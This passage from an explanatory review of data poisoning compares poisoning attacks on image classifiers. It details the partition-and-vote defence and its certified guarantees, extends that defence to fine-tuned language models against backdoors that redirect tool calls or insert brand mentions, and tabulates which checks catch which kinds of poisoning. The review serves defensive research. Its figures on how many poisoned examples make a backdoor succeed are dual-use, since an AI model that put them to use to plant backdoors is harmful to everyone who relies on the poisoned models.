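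The benchmark also showed that an equal poisoning rate does not make tests comparable, because the ranking of attacks can change with the size of the training set. Schwarzschild and colleagues kept the rate at 1 per cent and each attack in its original settings, but increased the training set from 500 images to 50,000. The convex polytope attack's success rate fell from 100 to 26 per cent, while the label-consistent backdoor's rose from 6 to 92 per cent.

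Even 1 per cent may be more than an attacker can control. In a small test, Schwarzschild and colleagues searched Google Images for each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes and found that the largest single source supplied between 5 and 14 of the first 100 results. In a dataset with 1,000 classes, someone who poisoned 10 per cent of one class would control only 0.01 per cent of the images.

*Generalization Bound and New Algorithm for Clean-Label Backdoor Attack* (2024) later found a similar drop for backdoors with correct labels. An existing attack of this type succeeded 96 per cent of the time in its own settings, but 23 per cent when pixel changes, including the trigger, could not exceed 16 steps. The paper presents a rival attack that did best under this limit, so its choice of limit deserves some caution.

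### Splitting the data and letting the models vote

Label cleaning, RONI and activation clustering each look for particular signs of poison, so they can miss attacks that lack those signs. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, proposed a defence that does not look for poison at all:

1. Assign each training example to one of *k* parts, using a fixed rule that depends only on that example, such as the sum of an image's pixel values.
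2. Train a separate model on each part.
3. Show a new input to all the models and return the class with the most votes.

Because the rule ignores all other examples, adding or removing one example changes only one part, and therefore at most one vote. The builder must also fix the order of the examples and the random seed, so that retraining on an unchanged part always gives the same model.

Suppose 50 models vote on a picture, 35 for "dog" and 15 for "cat". An attacker who inserts or removes nine training examples can switch at most nine votes, which leaves "dog" ahead by 26 to 24. Ten changes can at most force a tie at 25 each, and the result then depends on the rule for breaking ties. In general, if the winner has *n*<sub>1</sub> votes and the runner-up *n*<sub>2</sub>, the prediction is safe against

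$$\left\lfloor \frac{n_1 - n_2 - t}{2} \right\rfloor$$

changes, where *t* is 1 if the runner-up would win a tie and 0 otherwise. If the 15 votes against "dog" were split between "cat" with 8 and "fox" with 7, the guarantee would rise from 9 or 10 changes to 13.

Altering an existing example counts as two changes, because it removes one example and inserts another, possibly in a different part of the training data. A guarantee against nine changes therefore covers only four altered examples.

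The guarantee holds whether the attacker changes labels, inputs or both, or deletes examples. It also applies to backdoors if the models vote on the image with the trigger, but it doesn't help if the trigger would also fool clean models. It doesn't cover weight poisoning, because the guarantee requires the builder to train the models honestly.

### What the guarantee costs

With more parts, there are more votes for the attacker to change, but each model learns from less data. Levine and Feizi measured both effects. In the table, the guarantee is the number of inserted or removed examples at which half of the test images were still both correctly classified and provably safe:

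| Dataset | Training images | Models | Accuracy | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 60,000 | 1,200 | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 60,000 | 3,000 | 93.4% | 509 |
| German traffic signs | 39,209 | 50 | 89.2% | 20 |
| German traffic signs | 39,209 | 100 | 55.9% | 4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 50 | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 250 | 55.7% | 5 |

On CIFAR-10, 50 models gave a guarantee of nine images, or 0.018 per cent of the training set. The ResNet-18 networks in the 2021 benchmark reached about 95 per cent accuracy on the same dataset, so the method loses roughly 25 points of accuracy, although Levine and Feizi used a different type of network. Increasing the number of models to 250 weakened the guarantee, because each model then had only about 200 training images and was right 35 per cent of the time.

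The defence loses much less accuracy if the attacker can change only labels, because all the models can then learn features from the whole set of images and only the labels have to be split. With 1,000 models, this version was 89 per cent accurate on CIFAR-10 and guaranteed half of the test images against 392 flipped labels, compared with 175 for the earlier randomised smoothing method.

Wang and Feizi (2023), in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, tested the general version on a larger dataset, a reduced-resolution copy of ImageNet with 1.28 million images and 1,000 classes. Accuracy fell from 52.5 per cent with one model to 35.9 per cent with three and 18.3 per cent with sixteen. Even a unanimous vote of sixteen models is safe against only eight changed examples.

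In practice, voting can stop larger attacks than it is guaranteed to stop. Wang and Feizi planted a backdoor with a single-pixel trigger in 1,281 images. It succeeded 67 per cent of the time against one model and 0.4 per cent of the time against sixteen models voting together. Splitting the data among the models leaves the poisoning rate about the same for each but reduces the number of poisoned images, here to about 80 per model. If a backdoor needs a certain number of examples to work, as the results on language models suggest, each model may then have too few. But a patch of 16 by 16 pixels was so easy to learn that a backdoor planted in 384 images, or about 24 per model, still succeeded 97 per cent of the time.

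### How far such guarantees reach now

In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, Ghitu and Wicker (2026) extended the method to fine-tuned language models. They split 50,000 examples of requests and tool calls into 500 parts and fine-tuned a copy of a 1-billion-parameter model on each. For the median test request, an attacker would have to change at least 249 examples, or 0.5 per cent of the data, to change the models' vote to a different valid tool. A guaranteed answer can still be wrong, since the vote picked the correct tool 67 per cent of the time, compared with 40 per cent for the model before fine-tuning.

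Running all 500 models one after another on a single graphics processor raised the response time from 0.3 to 150 seconds. Running them in parallel would avoid the delay but require far more hardware. The guarantee also covers only the fine-tuning data, so a backdoor already in the pretrained model would be in all 500 copies.

Longer answers are harder to protect, because a change to one word affects every word after it. In another test, Ghitu and Wicker split a set of human preferences into 20 parts and trained three models this way. With simple voting, a guarantee against one changed example covered about the first six tokens of an answer on average, and a guarantee against nine changed examples covered less than one token. A more elaborate voting rule raised these averages to about eight tokens and one.

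As on ImageNet, the defence did better against an actual attack than its guarantee implies. When 10 per cent of the preferences were poisoned to make the models mention subjects such as Tesla or Starbucks, the attack succeeded up to 49 per cent of the time against a single model and at most 6 per cent of the time against the vote.

The standard calculation is also pessimistic, because it assumes that one changed example can always switch a model's vote. If each of the 50 models in the earlier example needed three flipped labels to change its answer, switching ten votes would take 30 flips, so the prediction would be safe against any 29. Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, calculated how many flips each model could withstand. With this method, ten models had a median guarantee of 219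 flipped labels on CIFAR-10, compared with 173 for 1,000 models. In several tests, a single model trained on all the data had stronger guarantees than an ensemble of the same type. These calculations cover only label changes, and the guarantees for neural networks are exact only for infinitely wide ones.

It is unclear how much defences against general poisoning can improve. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) conjectures an upper limit on the poison that any learner can withstand, and argues that partition-and-vote comes within a constant factor of that limit if the models learn as efficiently as possible from few examples. Even if the conjecture holds, the constant factor could be large in practice.

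### The kinds of poisoning against the three checks

A builder who does not use such a defence depends on inspecting the data, monitoring accuracy and inspecting the trained model. The table sets the evidence from all the cases above against these checks. An asterisk marks a cell that neither Khan and Abusaqer nor Schwarzschild and colleagues tested under fixed conditions:

| Kind of poisoning | Data inspection | Accuracy monitoring | Model inspection |
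|---|---|---|---|
| Label, many flips | Rechecking a sample of labels finds it* | Detects it in linear models; random flips barely affect random forests | No trigger to find* |
| Label, a few chosen flips | Rechecking a sample usually misses it* | Misses it* | No trigger to find* |
| Feature, general damage | Labels look right; testing each example catches some attacks* | Detects it if the test data is clean* | No evidence* |
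| Feature, one target | People miss most of it; software finds some attacks* | Misses it* | Misses it* |
| Backdoor | Often finds false labels; correct labels are harder* | Misses it | Finds some triggers, with false alarms* |
| Causal | Finds absurd values and obvious gaps; misses plausible records* | Mostly misses it* | Experts can dispute a link or an effect* |

Only two of the eighteen cells are based on a fixed-condition study, and both concern accuracy monitoring. Schwarzschild and colleagues measured how often attacks succeeded, but not whether anyone would notice them. Both studies tested backdoors, but we can't use those results to combine the studies into one ranking, because one used false labels at rates of 5 to 20 per cent and the other used correct labels at 1 per cent.

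For data inspection, the test with professional annotators and the SAGE experiments each covered several attacks, but neither included causal poisoning.

No published study seems to compare causal poisoning with the other kinds under the same conditions. One obstacle is that image datasets such as CIFAR-10 have no known treatment effect to corrupt. A fair test could use simulated patient records with known diagnoses and a known drug effect, and let every attacker change the same number of records. The effect audits described earlier already use simulated data, but they test only attacks on an estimated effect.
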